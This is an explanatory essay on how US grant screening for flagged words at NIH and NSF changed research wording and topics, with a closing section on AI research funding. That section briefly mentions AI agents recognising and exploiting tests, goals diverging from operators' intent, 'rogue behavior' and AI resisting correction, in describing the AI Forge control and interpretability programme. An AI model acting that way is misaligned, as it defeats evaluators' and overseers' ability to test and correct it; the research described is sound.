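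Officials' advice also went beyond DEI. KFF Health News' *Scientists say NIH officials told them to scrub mRNA references on grants* (2025) reported two cases involving mRNA, the technology behind several Covid-19 vaccines. NIH officials told a vaccine scientist in New York State to remove all references to mRNA vaccines from future applications. This scientist had only described how well the vaccines worked and did not study them, so the deletion would not affect the research. In Philadelphia, an NIH project officer flagged another scientist's pending grant because it had "an mRNA vaccine component". Deleting the term from that application would have hidden part of the project, and the scientist still did not know whether NIH would cancel such grants.

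A federal court threw out NIH's DEI directives in June 2025, but NIH continued to screen grants under new rules. In August its director, Jay Bhattacharya, ordered a review of all grants and wrote that there was no list of "banned words". In December the agency introduced a "text analysis tool" that searches applications and existing awards for terms that might conflict with the administration's priorities.

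Under guidance described in NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’*, staff at the relevant NIH institute must evaluate an award themselves when the screening tool finds a flagged word. If they find a conflict, NIH issues no new money until they have resolved it with the researchers. They must end any award that is "fully out of alignment" and cannot be renegotiated.

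NIH's guidance treats "health equity" as too vague and suggests that researchers name a particular health disparity instead. There is a reasonable scientific case for this, because a gap in death rates is easier to measure than "equity". But the guidance also excludes research on disparities caused by poverty, employment or immigration, on the grounds that medicine does not directly influence them. A team that studies how unemployment affects heart disease can't become eligible by rewording its proposal. The guidance tells staff that they are "not just 'changing words'", so in some cases NIH was officially asking for changes of topic.

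Changing a flagged word can be enough to resolve the flag. An NIH programme director told Government Executive in 2026 (*‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’*) that if the tool flagged "diverse perspectives", staff could either write a justification or have the researcher change the phrase to "various perspectives". The director did not know who makes the final decision on whether a flagged word is acceptable, and an NIH spokesperson did not answer when Government Executive asked which official does.

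NIH has not given its staff the list of words, so some have tried to reconstruct it from flagged grants. 27unihted, a group of current and former NIH staff who oppose the screening, reports that colleagues collected every term flagged at four institutes between autumn 2025 and early 2026. The group's *Fact Check, Part 3* says these included "African American" and "Asian American" but not "white American". NIH later removed many such names from the list, though the tool still flagged "Latinx" in mid-April 2026.

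The group advises applicants not to censor themselves in advance, because people who cannot see the list will probably delete more than they need to. An environmental researcher told NPR that some colleagues were already nervous about the word "biodiversity" because it contains "diversity" (*Scientists worry about free speech rights under the Trump administration*, 2025).

### The fall before the inauguration

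Mehta and Jena studied 17,701 newly awarded NIH grants and found that diversity language fell 25% between January 2024 and June 2025, the figure BMJ Group reported. They counted words from lists that The New York Times and the free-speech group PEN America had compiled, such as "abortion", "climate change" and "women".

Most of the decline happened in a single month. Between October and November 2024, the rate fell 51%, from 11.11 to 5.42 listed words per 1,000. Joe Biden was still president, and NSF and NIH had not begun to screen grants for these words.

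Comparing the 51% with the 25% also shows that the 51% is a poor measure of lasting change. If the rate stayed at its November level until June, it must have been about 7.2 in January 2024, which would make October unusually high. If October was typical, the rate must have partly recovered after November.

Fear of the next administration could explain some of the fall. Cruz's staff published their report on 9 October, and Trump won the election on 5 November. But scientists usually write an abstract many months before NIH makes the award, so those whose grants were awarded in November could have responded only by editing their abstracts at the last minute.

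Someone may also have edited abstracts after NIH issued the awards. Xie and colleagues infer this from continuing awards issued in the first months of fiscal year 2025, before Trump took office. Among those that had contained a screened term the year before, 22.8% had a different abstract from the year before, compared with 0.8% of the others. An abstract dated November 2024 may therefore show what was acceptable in mid-2025.

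These revisions probably explain only part of the drop. Even if every revised summary had lost all its listed words, and new awards followed the same pattern, the rate would have fallen by only about 23%. October awards belong to the same fiscal year, so later editing should have affected them too.

A third possibility is that NIH funded different kinds of projects in the two months. A batch of awards for training or minority health in October would raise that month's rate even if no applicant changed their wording. Comparing October and November in earlier years would help test this, as would separate counts for each subject, which Mehta and Jena did not make.

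Their second analysis compares 2024 and 2025 abstracts from the same projects, so a different mix of projects can't explain the result. In 1,967 pairs of abstracts, people deleted listed words at ten times the rate of other words. This is much better evidence of deliberate editing than the 51%, though it doesn't show whether researchers or NIH staff made the deletions, or whether the research also changed.

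### Projects that left the count

To find out what the edits did, Xie and colleagues followed 37,790 NIH projects that received another year of funding in fiscal year 2025 without having to compete again. They compared the old and new versions of each project's summary (the title, abstract and statement of relevance to public health), then checked the summaries against trial records and librarians' subject headings, which the NIH reviews did not cover.

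Among projects whose 2024 abstract contained a screened term, 39.7% had none left in 2025. A year earlier, the figure was 4 of 5,242 (0.08%). Harmless uses such as "a minority of cells" nearly always survived, so whoever made the changes was reading for meaning. When NIH paid on time, 27.8% of these abstracts lost every screened term, compared with 54.6% when it paid more than 90 days late. This is what one would expect if NIH withheld money until researchers changed the text, although difficult cases may also have taken longer for other reasons.

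Many edits removed the names of groups of people, and these names help indicate who takes part in a study. In new awards with trial data, the share of Black participants was 60 percentage points higher when the title named Black people than when the summary did not mention them.

To see what the editors were reacting to, Xie and colleagues compared terms on the Cruz list with similar terms not on it. They chose that list because Cruz's staff had published it before any of the edits. By one account, NIH built its 2025 tool from words common in the grants it had already ended, so using those words to explain why the grants ended would be circular.

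Editors were more likely to remove a group's name if it shared a sentence with a listed term. Names of Hispanic populations remained in 22.8% of revised summaries when every mention shared a sentence with a listed term, and in 43.9% when at least one mention did not. The exact wording of the name also mattered, since the Cruz list includes "Hispanic community" but not "Hispanic" alone. In summaries that used both listed and unlisted terms, editors removed the listed ones 33.6% of the time and the unlisted ones 25.6% of the time.

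Knowing whether the project really studied the group made little difference to these predictions once the wording was known. That comparison uses only 332 cases, and Xie and colleagues can't rule out that editors spared some projects because of their research.

NIH's count of minority health projects changed when project summaries were reworded. In 2025, the summaries of 281 continuing projects in that category no longer named a racial or ethnic group. NIH still funded all 281 but no longer counted 237 of them in the category. Reviewers examined a random 50 of those 237, mixed with other projects, without knowing which had been dropped. They judged that 42 of the 50 had met NIH's definition of minority health research the year before.

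NIH's published total for minority health research fell from $2.61 billion to $1.94 billion in one year. Among the awards that Xie and colleagues could analyse, about a fifth of the net fall came from projects that were no longer labelled as minority health research after they dropped the term. Most of the decline therefore has other causes, such as grants ending without enough new ones to replace them.

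There is little evidence that the research carried on as before under a blander description. Reviewers compared both versions of 70 summaries from which a name had been removed, and found that 49 had new aims as well as new wording, while only 20 had changed the wording alone. Suppose a team had planned to test a blood pressure drug in Black patients and now says it will test the drug in "patients". The team has only relabelled the study if it still enrols the same people, but it has made a topic shift if it enrols whoever comes to the clinic.

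Trial records can sometimes show which of these happened. In projects whose summaries stopped naming a group, 45 active trials had named that group in their entry rules, and 7 of them later stopped naming it too. In projects with unchanged summaries, 5 of 105 trials stopped naming the group. Some teams may therefore have changed whom they study, but the numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance. Projects that had dropped a group's name were about as likely as the others to register a new trial that named the group. Most of the later papers reported work done before 2025, so it may take several more years to find out what the teams did next.

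### Targeting words and targeting people

Xie and colleagues distinguish between "word targeting", in which officials object to the text, and "population targeting", in which they object to research on a particular group. A researcher can satisfy the first objection by editing but not the second, so in that case officials end the award. The table compares two populations on both measures. The last column shows how much more often NIH ended awards that named the group than awards that did not, adjusted for the number of listed terms, the NIH institute and the type of award.

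| Population named | Listed terms removed | Unlisted terms removed | Extra terminations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic people | 33.6% | 25.6% | 3.2 percentage points |
| Sexual and gender minorities | 51.3% | 48.7% | 37.8 percentage points |

For Hispanic people, whether a term was listed made some difference to how often editors removed it, and terminations were only slightly more common than expected. For sexual and gender minorities, editors removed listed and unlisted terms at similar rates, and NIH ended 46.7% of awards concerning these groups at some point, compared with 4.8% of all awards. The termination figures are stronger evidence of a difference between the two populations than the removal rates, because the gap between listed and unlisted terms does not differ significantly between them.

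In February 2025 NIH ended Tara McKay's grant at Vanderbilt University for research on the health of older LGBTQ people. In its letter, which NPR reviewed, NIH called research based on gender identity "often unscientific" and said it did nothing for the health of many Americans. This case fits population targeting especially well because McKay could not have answered that objection by choosing different words.

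Some officials may have objected mainly to gender identity, though, and research on gay men may have suffered because the two topics often appear in the same grants. In summaries that mentioned both gender identity and sexual orientation, editors removed the terms for gender identity about 21 percentage points more often than those for sexual orientation. Trump had also signed an order specifically against "gender ideology". But NIH's search terms for University of California grants included "sexual orientation", according to CalMatters' *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions*.

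Screening for words can also end a project if officials don't let the researcher edit. NIH cancelled an $800,000 study of discrimination and health among older gay men because its title contained "structural racism", Higher Ed Dive reported. NIH also cancelled a study of dementia among Black women over the same phrase. Under the December 2025 guidance, staff might have asked both teams to replace the phrase and then released the money. NIH has since reinstated both grants under court orders.

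In all, NIH ended roughly 2,200 grants in 2025, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest*. The administration cut off some of these grants to punish particular universities, not because of their wording or research topics. Many of the terminations were temporary. Of the awards naming sexual and gender minorities, 36.0% had ended but were possibly running again by March 2026, and 10.7% were still terminated. Another 15.4% had continued but no longer named these groups. Counting all of these awards as lost research would greatly exaggerate the damage, but a reinstated project may still have lost staff or its participants' trust while the money was frozen.

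The terminations may also have shaped later screening. According to a class action filed in September 2026, NIH built its text tool from a database of words that appeared frequently in the grants it ended in 2025. Xie and colleagues have not seen that database. If the claim is right, a phrase could have become suspect just because it was common in grants that officials had cancelled for other reasons.

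Few researchers have restored the words they deleted from their project summaries. By the end of September 2026, new records were available for 200 projects whose summaries had lost the name of a group, and only 3 of those records included the name again. The court had thrown out the original directives more than a year earlier, and NIH had taken many such names off its list. But researchers still could not see the list, and those who put a name back would have risked another delay to their funding.

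## Do the words matter apart from the money?

NSF and NIH could withhold money until someone changed a grant's text, so their screening cannot show how much the flagged words mattered by themselves. Economics offers a better test, because the federal government pays for little of it and does not control what economists write in their papers. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) asked whether economists at universities that depend heavily on federal money avoided the flagged words anyway.

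### Economists and the flagged words

Economists often post working papers, which are public drafts, before journal review. A change in what they write can therefore show up within months, without any involvement from journal editors. Rohner and colleagues collected 28,081 working papers posted between January 2020 and June 2026 and classified 15,022 as American and 2,943 as British, based on where the authors worked.

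They called a US university exposed if the federal share of its research spending was above the national median, and a US paper exposed if at least half its authors worked at such universities. Then they used difference-in-differences:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of papers containing a sensitive word falls from 12% to 10% in the exposed group and rises from 12% to 13% in the other. The estimate is −2 − 1 = −3, a relative fall of three percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general loss of interest in gender. It also assumes that the two shares would have moved in parallel if the government had done nothing, as they roughly did before 2025.

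The flagged words were 197 terms compiled by The New York Times. Many have politically neutral meanings in economics, where "equity" can mean shares in a company, "bias" a statistical error and "race" a contest between firms. Rohner and colleagues had a language model read each abstract and decide whether a flagged word concerned gender, race, the environment, economic inequality or something else. They counted the first three as sensitive. They checked the model's sorting against the subject codes that economists choose for their own papers. Of the papers the model linked to gender, 35% had the code for the economics of gender, compared with 0.3% of the others.

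After the start of 2025, the share of exposed papers with a flagged word in a sensitive context fell by 2.7 percentage points relative to less exposed papers (p = 0.025). The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 5 points. About 11% of all papers in the sample used a flagged word this way, so a fall of 2.7 points is large, but one of 0.3 would be hard to notice. Estimating each year separately gives a fall of 2.5 points (p = 0.052).

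When Rohner and colleagues counted flagged words regardless of context, the drop disappeared. This makes sense if economists were responding to what the list was about, since someone who studies the stock market has no reason to avoid the word "equity". But it means the main result depends on the language model's sorting. A rougher measure that needs no sorting, the number of flagged words per page of the full paper, gave mixed results. Exposed papers became 2.0 points less likely to be among those with the most flagged words per page (p = 0.097), but no less likely to be above the median.

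The result also weakens when the comparison follows individual economists. Rohner and colleagues classified each author by the university where they worked before 2025 and compared that author's papers before and after. The relative fall was only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.221). When they classified each paper by its whole team, still comparing within authors, the relative fall was 2.7 points (p = 0.047).

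The gap may exist because economists at exposed universities still wrote about gender, but did so more often with colleagues from less exposed ones. That would move research between teams without reducing it. Rohner and colleagues found no general movement of authors between the two kinds of team, but this doesn't rule out movement for sensitive papers only. Another possibility is that economists across the United States became more cautious. When economists are classified by their own university, even the less exposed Americans used fewer flagged words in sensitive contexts relative to British economists, by 2.3 points, though this too could be chance (p = 0.12). If both American groups became more cautious, the difference between them understates the total response.

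Rohner and colleagues had the model judge what each abstract was about without referring to the list, to separate relabelling from topic shifts. Exposed economists' use of flagged words about the environment fell by 1.0 point (p = 0.061), but how often they wrote about the environment did not clearly change. This looks like relabelling, which would have been easy because the list included "climate crisis" but not "climate change". Gender and race are harder to discuss without a flagged word, and 85% of earlier papers on them had used one. The share of papers that either used a flagged word about gender or race or discussed those topics fell by 1.7 points, almost as much as the share that used a flagged word. This hints at a topic shift, but neither decline is statistically significant.

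### Papers without federal money

Only 17.7% of the American papers acknowledge money from any federal agency. Rohner and colleagues removed those papers and found a similar fall in the rest. No official could have withheld a grant for such a paper or demanded a new abstract. If its authors avoided a flagged word because of the government, they were probably censoring themselves. They may have wanted to protect a future grant application, or colleagues in the medical school who depended on NIH grants.

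Differences between universities fit this explanation. Rohner and colleagues considered together how much federal research money a university received and what share of its research money was federal. Sensitive words fell more where the share was higher (p = 0.005), but not where the amount was higher. A small university that gets nearly all its research money from the federal government has more to fear than a rich one that receives more but could manage without it.

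Economists may also have dropped words because their universities told them to, which is not self-censorship in the sense used here. Universities that depend on federal money had good reason to tell staff to be careful, and many had publicly closed diversity offices or removed DEI language from their websites. Adjusting for these public steps left the estimate almost unchanged, but the data would not include private instructions, such as a dean's email to a department.

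A shortage of money could also have indirectly affected what economists wrote. Rohner and colleagues identified 53 universities that announced hiring freezes, layoffs or smaller doctoral intakes and blamed federal cuts. If the shortage itself had an effect, sensitive words should have become rarer after each announcement, but the researchers found no further fall (p = 0.78). The use of sensitive words may have fallen by a further 1.7 points at nine universities where the government froze or cancelled funding for the whole institution (p = 0.11), but nine is a very small sample.

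Rohner and colleagues say they did not isolate the effect of the list of words. Within a few weeks, economists saw executive orders, newspaper reports about "banned words" and the first screening of grants, and the estimate covers their response to all of it. The study separates the effect of the vocabulary fairly well from that of an author's own grant, but not from that of the threat that came with it.

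### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The opposite case is a funder that offers extra money for a new topic and threatens nobody. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when NIH set money aside for subjects it had chosen. Myers compared the wording of each call with the abstracts scientists had already published, then looked at who applied.

Myers concluded that it takes a substantial amount of money to make a scientist work on even slightly different topics. An early draft estimated that a change of one standard deviation, which Myers considered "a qualitatively small difference", would require four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019) illustrates a change of about this size with a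 scientist who switches from developing a vaccine against one virus to developing one against another, using the same laboratory animal and approach.

Familiarity with the subject mattered much more than the size of the award. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity to a call was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists responded only modestly to larger sums. Dinerstein adds that many winners of targeted awards returned to their earlier interests when the awards ended.

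Relabelling is so common partly because a new topic may require different equipment, new data and years of reading. If a funder changes its vocabulary but not its budget or its selection of projects, most researchers will probably change the title rather than the topic.

But Myers's estimate may not apply to researchers who feel threatened. A scientist who ignored one of NIH's special calls could still apply for an ordinary grant, so they lost little by refusing. Someone who fears losing all their federal funding has a stronger reason to change their research. They can also do so more easily, because dropping the sensitive part of a project, such as condom use, is much easier than becoming an expert on something else. Myers may also have been observing people who were unusually hard to persuade, because NIH had most reason to set money aside for subjects that scientists were neglecting.

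### The 2001 limits on stem-cell funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body, but he did not ask scientists to change the words they used. Federal grants could pay for research on cell lines (self-renewing cultures) that already existed, but not for creating new lines or studying them. Scientists could still use private or state money for both.

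The first federal grants for embryonic stem cell research came under Bush, so his policy didn't take existing grants away. NIH had invited proposals under President Clinton but had not funded any. But many scientists had hoped for more generous rules, and most of the approved cell lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them less useful for developing treatments. A laboratory that used private money for new lines and federal money for old ones had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate.

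Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect using citations rather than keywords. They took 16 important papers on these cells from a report NIH published just before the policy, and counted the later papers that cited them. Scientists who relabel their work still normally cite the discoveries it builds on, so this method can find research that a keyword search would miss. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that it would fail if researchers had also changed their citations to avoid a funder's attention.

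The study compared papers on human embryonic stem cells by American and foreign authors, then subtracted the same difference for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but Bush's policy covered only stem cells. By this measure, American research on human embryonic stem cells was about 51% below its expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002–03 and 29% below in 2004–07. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable.

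Researchers at the 25 leading universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere in the United States recovered only partly. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Working with foreign colleagues also helped, since papers by these teams fell behind only in 2001. But money and prestige did not remove the burden entirely. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, a leading biology laboratory in San Diego, said, "I'm limiting my effort in this field," because raising private funds and running a separate laboratory took resources from other work.

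Some researchers could have switched to stem cells from adults or animals. Furman and colleagues thought this likely enough to reject that research as their main benchmark. When they tried it anyway, American work on human embryonic cells clearly trailed the benchmark only in 2002 and 2003. A large switch should have made the gap look bigger by raising American output in the benchmark. The smaller gap suggests that American stem-cell research in general lost some ground. Many laboratories used both kinds of cell, so a restriction on one may have slowed work on the other. Several Asian countries were also investing heavily.

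The timing suggests that uncertainty was part of the cause. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project took six months to a year to produce a paper, so a policy announced in August 2001 can't explain much of that year's decline. Bush's narrow election victory and the months without a decision may have made scientists reluctant to start projects. Something similar happened years later, when a temporary ban interrupted federal funding. According to California Healthline's *Survey*, 50 of 370 stem-cell researchers said they were delaying plans for embryonic research, and 34 said they were shifting away from it.

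### Seven cases compared

The table compares these three studies with the four earlier cases. "Threat" means that researchers or funders had reason to expect a loss that had not yet happened.

| Case | Words | Money | Threat | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms research at the CDC, 1996 | Ambiguous ban on promoting gun control | Congress removed the programme's budget | Strong | Abandonment by the main funder, and some work under other health topics |
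| NIH research on sex and drugs, 2003 | No rule, only informal advice | Unchanged | Strong | Much relabelling, some topic shifts and dropped studies |
| Climate research at NSF, 2017 | No rule, only informal advice | Slightly fewer awards overall | Moderate | Relabelling of unknown extent |
| NSF and NIH screening, 2025 | Flagged words | Delayed or withdrawn | Strong | Relabelling, topic shifts and ended projects |
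| Economics papers, 2025 | Flagged words, with no force over papers | Little direct federal funding | Strong for some universities | Probably relabelling on the environment, unclear on gender and race |
| Human embryonic stem cells, 2001 | Unchanged | New grants, for old cell lines only | Moderate | A sharp fall, then recovery through other funders and foreign partners |
| NIH targeted calls | Calls for chosen topics | Extra money | None | Few topic shifts, often temporary |

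About a sixth of the 2003 researchers dropped a study even though they kept their grants. The scientists Myers studied mostly stayed with what they knew, despite the chance of extra money. Fear of a loss seems to change research more readily than the prospect of a gain, but the comparison is rough because Kempner's survey and Myers's application records measure very different things.

Whether a line of research survives seems to depend mainly on access to other funding. Stem-cell scientists at rich universities found donors, and their output recovered within a few years. Firearms researchers found no full substitute for CDC funding, and their field remained small for much longer.

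None of the seven cases involved a change in an official term while both the money and the threat of losing it stayed the same, so they can't be used to measure the effect of words separately. They do suggest that vocabulary matters chiefly as a signal of which projects may lose support, and a flagged word is a clear signal. Renaming a whole field, with no sign that any project will lose its grant, should lead mostly to relabelling, but this is a prediction from the seven cases and none of them tests it.

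### Other reasons the words may change

Even a careful word count can mislead if something else changed at the same time. The simplest problem, which also affects the climate counts, is a fall in the number of awards. Moynihan, in *Alert*, used internal NIH data to forecast that two large institutes, for ageing and mental health, would fund only a third or a quarter as many project grants as the year before. Measuring the share of abstracts that contain a term, instead of the number, corrects for such cuts only if they fall evenly. If the mental health institute shrinks and the cancer institute does not, "trauma" becomes rarer across NIH even if every psychologist writes as before.

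The people and rules that select proposals can also change. In November 2025, NIH (2025) announced a common funding strategy for all its institutes. Peer review scores still count, but NIH (2026) lists fit with the agency's mission, programme balance, career stage and geographic balance among the other criteria. The same set of applications could therefore lead to awards with different vocabularies in 2024 and 2026.

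Scientific fashion is harder to measure. Interest in a subject can rise after a striking discovery or a public event and fade when the easy questions run out. In economics, fashion moved in the opposite direction from the government. The number of papers with a flagged word in a sensitive context rose in 2024 and 2025 to more than 500 a year, even as exposed universities fell behind less exposed ones. A count without a comparison group would have missed this relative fall. But a comparison group removes the effect of fashion only if both groups follow it equally, and departments at federally dependent universities may have different specialities.

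A more recent complication is that researchers now use language models to draft and revise proposals. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, obtained all the NSF and NIH proposals that two large universities submitted for 2021–25, including the rejected ones, and examined the public abstracts of all awards. To detect model use, they had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, recorded which words became more or less common, and looked for the same pattern in later abstracts. Signs of model use rose sharply from 2023, two years before the screening began.

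Abstracts with more signs of model use were also closer in content to what the same agency had funded the year before. Moving from low to high use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points among NSF awards and about four among NIH awards. These comparisons are between abstracts by the same investigator, so they don't simply reflect conventional scientists using the software more. Still, Qian and colleagues treat them as associations. A researcher in a hurry might both choose a safe topic and let a model write the abstract.

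Qian and colleagues tested whether this happened because models make everyone sound alike. They measured the distinctiveness of the 2021 abstracts before and after the model rewrote them, and the scores barely changed. This suggests that the later proposals had become more conventional in substance as well as style. But the test covers only the rewriting of a finished abstract, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a scientist asks a model for ideas or tells it to remove anything a political appointee might dislike.

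That last request makes relabelling almost effortless. A scientist who once had to guess which words were risky and replace them one by one can now ask for ten neutral versions of a paragraph. Models might also spread the new vocabulary to applicants who aren't worried about flagged words, if they imitate recent awards from which others have already removed those words. But a model trained mostly on older abstracts might keep suggesting "diverse" and "underrepresented", which would slow the change. The net effect could be either more or fewer flagged words.

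Changes in language model use would affect the economics study's result only if exposed economists changed their use more than other economists did around the start of 2025. Simple before-and-after counts of grant abstracts don't make this comparison, so any change in model use could distort them. Researchers could check the counts by testing whether flagged words declined as much in abstracts with almost no sign of model use. Qian and colleagues found many such abstracts: those from 2023 onwards fell into two clusters, one with almost no detectable use and one in which models had apparently altered roughly 10–15% of the sentences.

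## Has AI research at universities changed with the vocabulary?

Nobody appears to have published a study of AI researchers like Rohner and colleagues' study of economists, so the overall effect on the field is unclear. The effect on particular subjects is easier to see. Since 2025, NSF has cancelled awards on misinformation and on bias in AI, and in 2026 it helped start a programme on two areas of AI safety research, interpretability and control.

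### The subjects NSF stopped supporting

On 18 April 2025, NSF (2025) published new priorities and began to cancel awards that did not fit them. It gave DEI, environmental justice and misinformation as examples of topics that did not fit. AI research in general was not at risk, since NSF listed AI among the administration's priorities.

NSF wrote that it would not support research "with the goal of combating" misinformation that someone could use to infringe on Americans' free speech. Read narrowly, this excludes projects that would help someone suppress opinions, but not a study of how false claims spread. The cuts went much further. The New York Times article *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025) described a cancelled grant at the Rochester Institute of Technology for a tool to detect AI-generated videos and photos. Eric Wustrow, a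 computer engineer in Colorado, lost an award for research on evading censorship in China, and suspected that officials had seen the word "censorship" and misunderstood it. Officials contended that misinformation research had led to the censorship of conservatives, but the newspaper found no calls for censorship in the abstracts it reviewed.

NSF cancelled Casey Fiesler's award for AI literacy, which she had considered the safest of her three NSF grants. She suspected that the word "misinformation" was the reason, but the part of NSF that funded the award may also have mattered. An NSF programme director told The New York Times that most of the first cancellations came from two education divisions.

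AI fairness is a less clear case. NSF did not name it as unwanted, but said that projects whose impact is "limited to subgroups of people" no longer fit. It still allows research on characteristics such as race or disability when they are "intrinsic to the research question". Suppose a team wants to know whether software that detects skin cancer makes more mistakes on dark skin. The team would have to compare patients by skin colour, which sounds intrinsic, but the results would mainly benefit people with dark skin. Applicants have some reason to expect the stricter reading. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* reports that NSF cancelled a computer scientist's study of how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information.

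NSF told applicants that "there is not a list of words" to avoid, but later told a court that it had used search terms from the Cruz report to find awards to cancel. Both statements can be true if it used the terms only on existing awards. NSF returns new proposals that conflict with its priorities, sometimes after experts have reviewed them.

There is no reliable count of the AI awards NSF has ended. *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation* (Lakhani, 2025) reports that by September 2025 NSF had cancelled more than 1,600 awards in all fields, worth over $1 billion, and that a judge had declined to stop the cancellations. Another court had already made NSF reinstate some awards in June. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that NSF then stopped updating its public list of terminations, and that public records also leave out suspensions, such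 as those of 18 grants at Berkeley in April 2026.

### How computing researchers responded

The best account of what researchers did next comes from software engineering, a neighbouring field. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (Hyrynsalmi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes GenderMag, a method for finding features of a program that work badly for some kinds of users. NSF rescinded both of the project's grants in 2025, weeks after approving its latest annual report. According to the paper, some researchers in the field had to change direction to keep supporting their students.

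Their evidence for a wider change is a count from Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. Publications on DEI in software engineering fell from about 36,700 in 2024 to about 33,000 in 2025, after three years of growth. This is weak evidence that researchers changed topics, because Google Scholar's totals are estimates, the search misses papers that describe the same work in other terms, and growth had already slowed to about 2% in 2024.

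Hyrynsalmi and colleagues also describe pressure on researchers with no evident tie to US funding. European researchers submitted a paper about diversity to a journal with an American publisher. The editor cited one of Trump's orders and asked them to soften several passages and replace "ensuring diversity" with "ensuring accuracy". That replacement changes the meaning, since a survey of male programmers can be accurate without including any women. The order did not cover what journals publish. The researchers refused, and a different publication, outside the United States, later accepted the paper.

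### From "safe" systems to "mission assurance"

NSF used to have a programme whose stated purpose was AI safety. In February 2023 it issued a call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), with two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. "Learning-enabled" systems rely on machine learning, as self-driving cars do. The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, according to ExecutiveGov. NSF has since archived the programme. Its last deadline was in January 2024, a year before Trump returned to office, so we cannot blame the new vocabulary for its end, although NSF might have renewed it under another president.

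In June 2026 NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge, a programme of university-led research on interpretability, control and robustness against attack, with the US institute as a partner. Its research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), has no heading that contains the word "safety", but its text covers "rogue behavior", systems whose learned goals diverge from what their operators intend, and AI agents that recognise a test and exploit it. The invented team from the first section, which wants tests that models cannot game, could apply under "Predictive Evaluation for Mission Assurance".

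The table compares AI Forge with the older programme, as described in NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*.

| Method | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Looking inside a model | "interpreting the internal logic of learned models" to find unexpected behaviour | Finding "which internal mechanisms cause a decision" |
| Watching a system in use | Monitoring for "anomalous system behaviors" | Reading "real-time behavioral signals" and correcting the system |
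| Testing beyond a fixed set of examples | Data from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" environments | Scenarios with realistic constraints and sudden disruptions |
| Stated purpose | Safety "with high levels of confidence" | National security |

Much research would fit either programme, so a team that moves from one to the other may only be relabelling its work. The difference in the last row could still change the research, because a team that has to show its tool helps a military operator may choose different models and test cases. Some academics will not want to work on weapons at all.

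Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, see AI Forge as relevant to their work. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents it as a way to get alignment research into government and military use. Each project may receive from $750,000 to $3 million or more for at most a year, which is short for a doctoral project. Interest is high, with nearly 130 responses to the first request for information, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions in August 2026 but no active projects, so there were no results to compare with older work.

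Security research has a larger and older source of funding. Under *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, NSF expects to spend about $60 million a year on roughly 75 awards, on subjects including attacks on AI systems. Every research proposal must describe a specific risk, malicious intent or threat. NSF advises applicants who study reliability without "malicious or deceptive threats" to seek funding elsewhere. The program therefore suits research on attackers much better than research on systems that fail without one.

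"Trustworthy AI" has survived as a name. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), a group of four universities, started in 2023 with $20 million from NSF and NIST. In August 2026 it awarded just over $515,000 to five teams for work that includes making autonomous drones safer and helping local governments with AI policy (Ventsias, 2026). When it announced its previous round, it used the terms "competitiveness" and "human flourishing" (TRAILS, 2025), which also appear in Trump's January 2025 order on AI. But the same sentence included "human rights", and "human flourishing" is common enough that the match may be a coincidence.

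### Two projects under two descriptions

The cancelled project in Rochester shows how much can depend on the stated purpose. A tool that detects AI-generated videos helps to combat misinformation, and NSF says it will not support such work if it could threaten free speech. The tool also helps to establish whether a video is authentic, and NSF invites work on "provenance and authenticity" in its security programme. That programme requires malicious intent, which the forger would have. Researchers would measure the detector's error rate to answer the question in either proposal, so the change would be pure relabelling.

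The second project is an NSF award for judging whether vehicles that use machine learning are safe around other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. According to the abstract, as copied by FindGrants, the project will produce both a yes-or-no verdict and a numerical measure of safety. The award number begins with 26, which normally means that NSF received the proposal in fiscal year 2026. The team could describe the same mathematics as a way to estimate the risk of "rare but catastrophic failures", which DARPA wants for mission assurance. It would be a topic shift if the team then tested military vehicles in a desert and never resumed its work on pedestrian safety.

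The team kept "safety" and "trustworthiness" in its abstract and still got the award, so neither word automatically disqualifies a proposal. But "safety" here means avoiding collisions. A count of abstracts containing "safety" would include both this project and research on whether an AI system might resist correction, so the count could stay level even if research on resisting correction disappeared.

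### What the available counts can show

There seems to be no published year-by-year count of NSF award abstracts containing "AI safety", "fairness", "trustworthy", "security" or "robustness" that extends past 2025. The awards and programmes described above are too few to show a trend.

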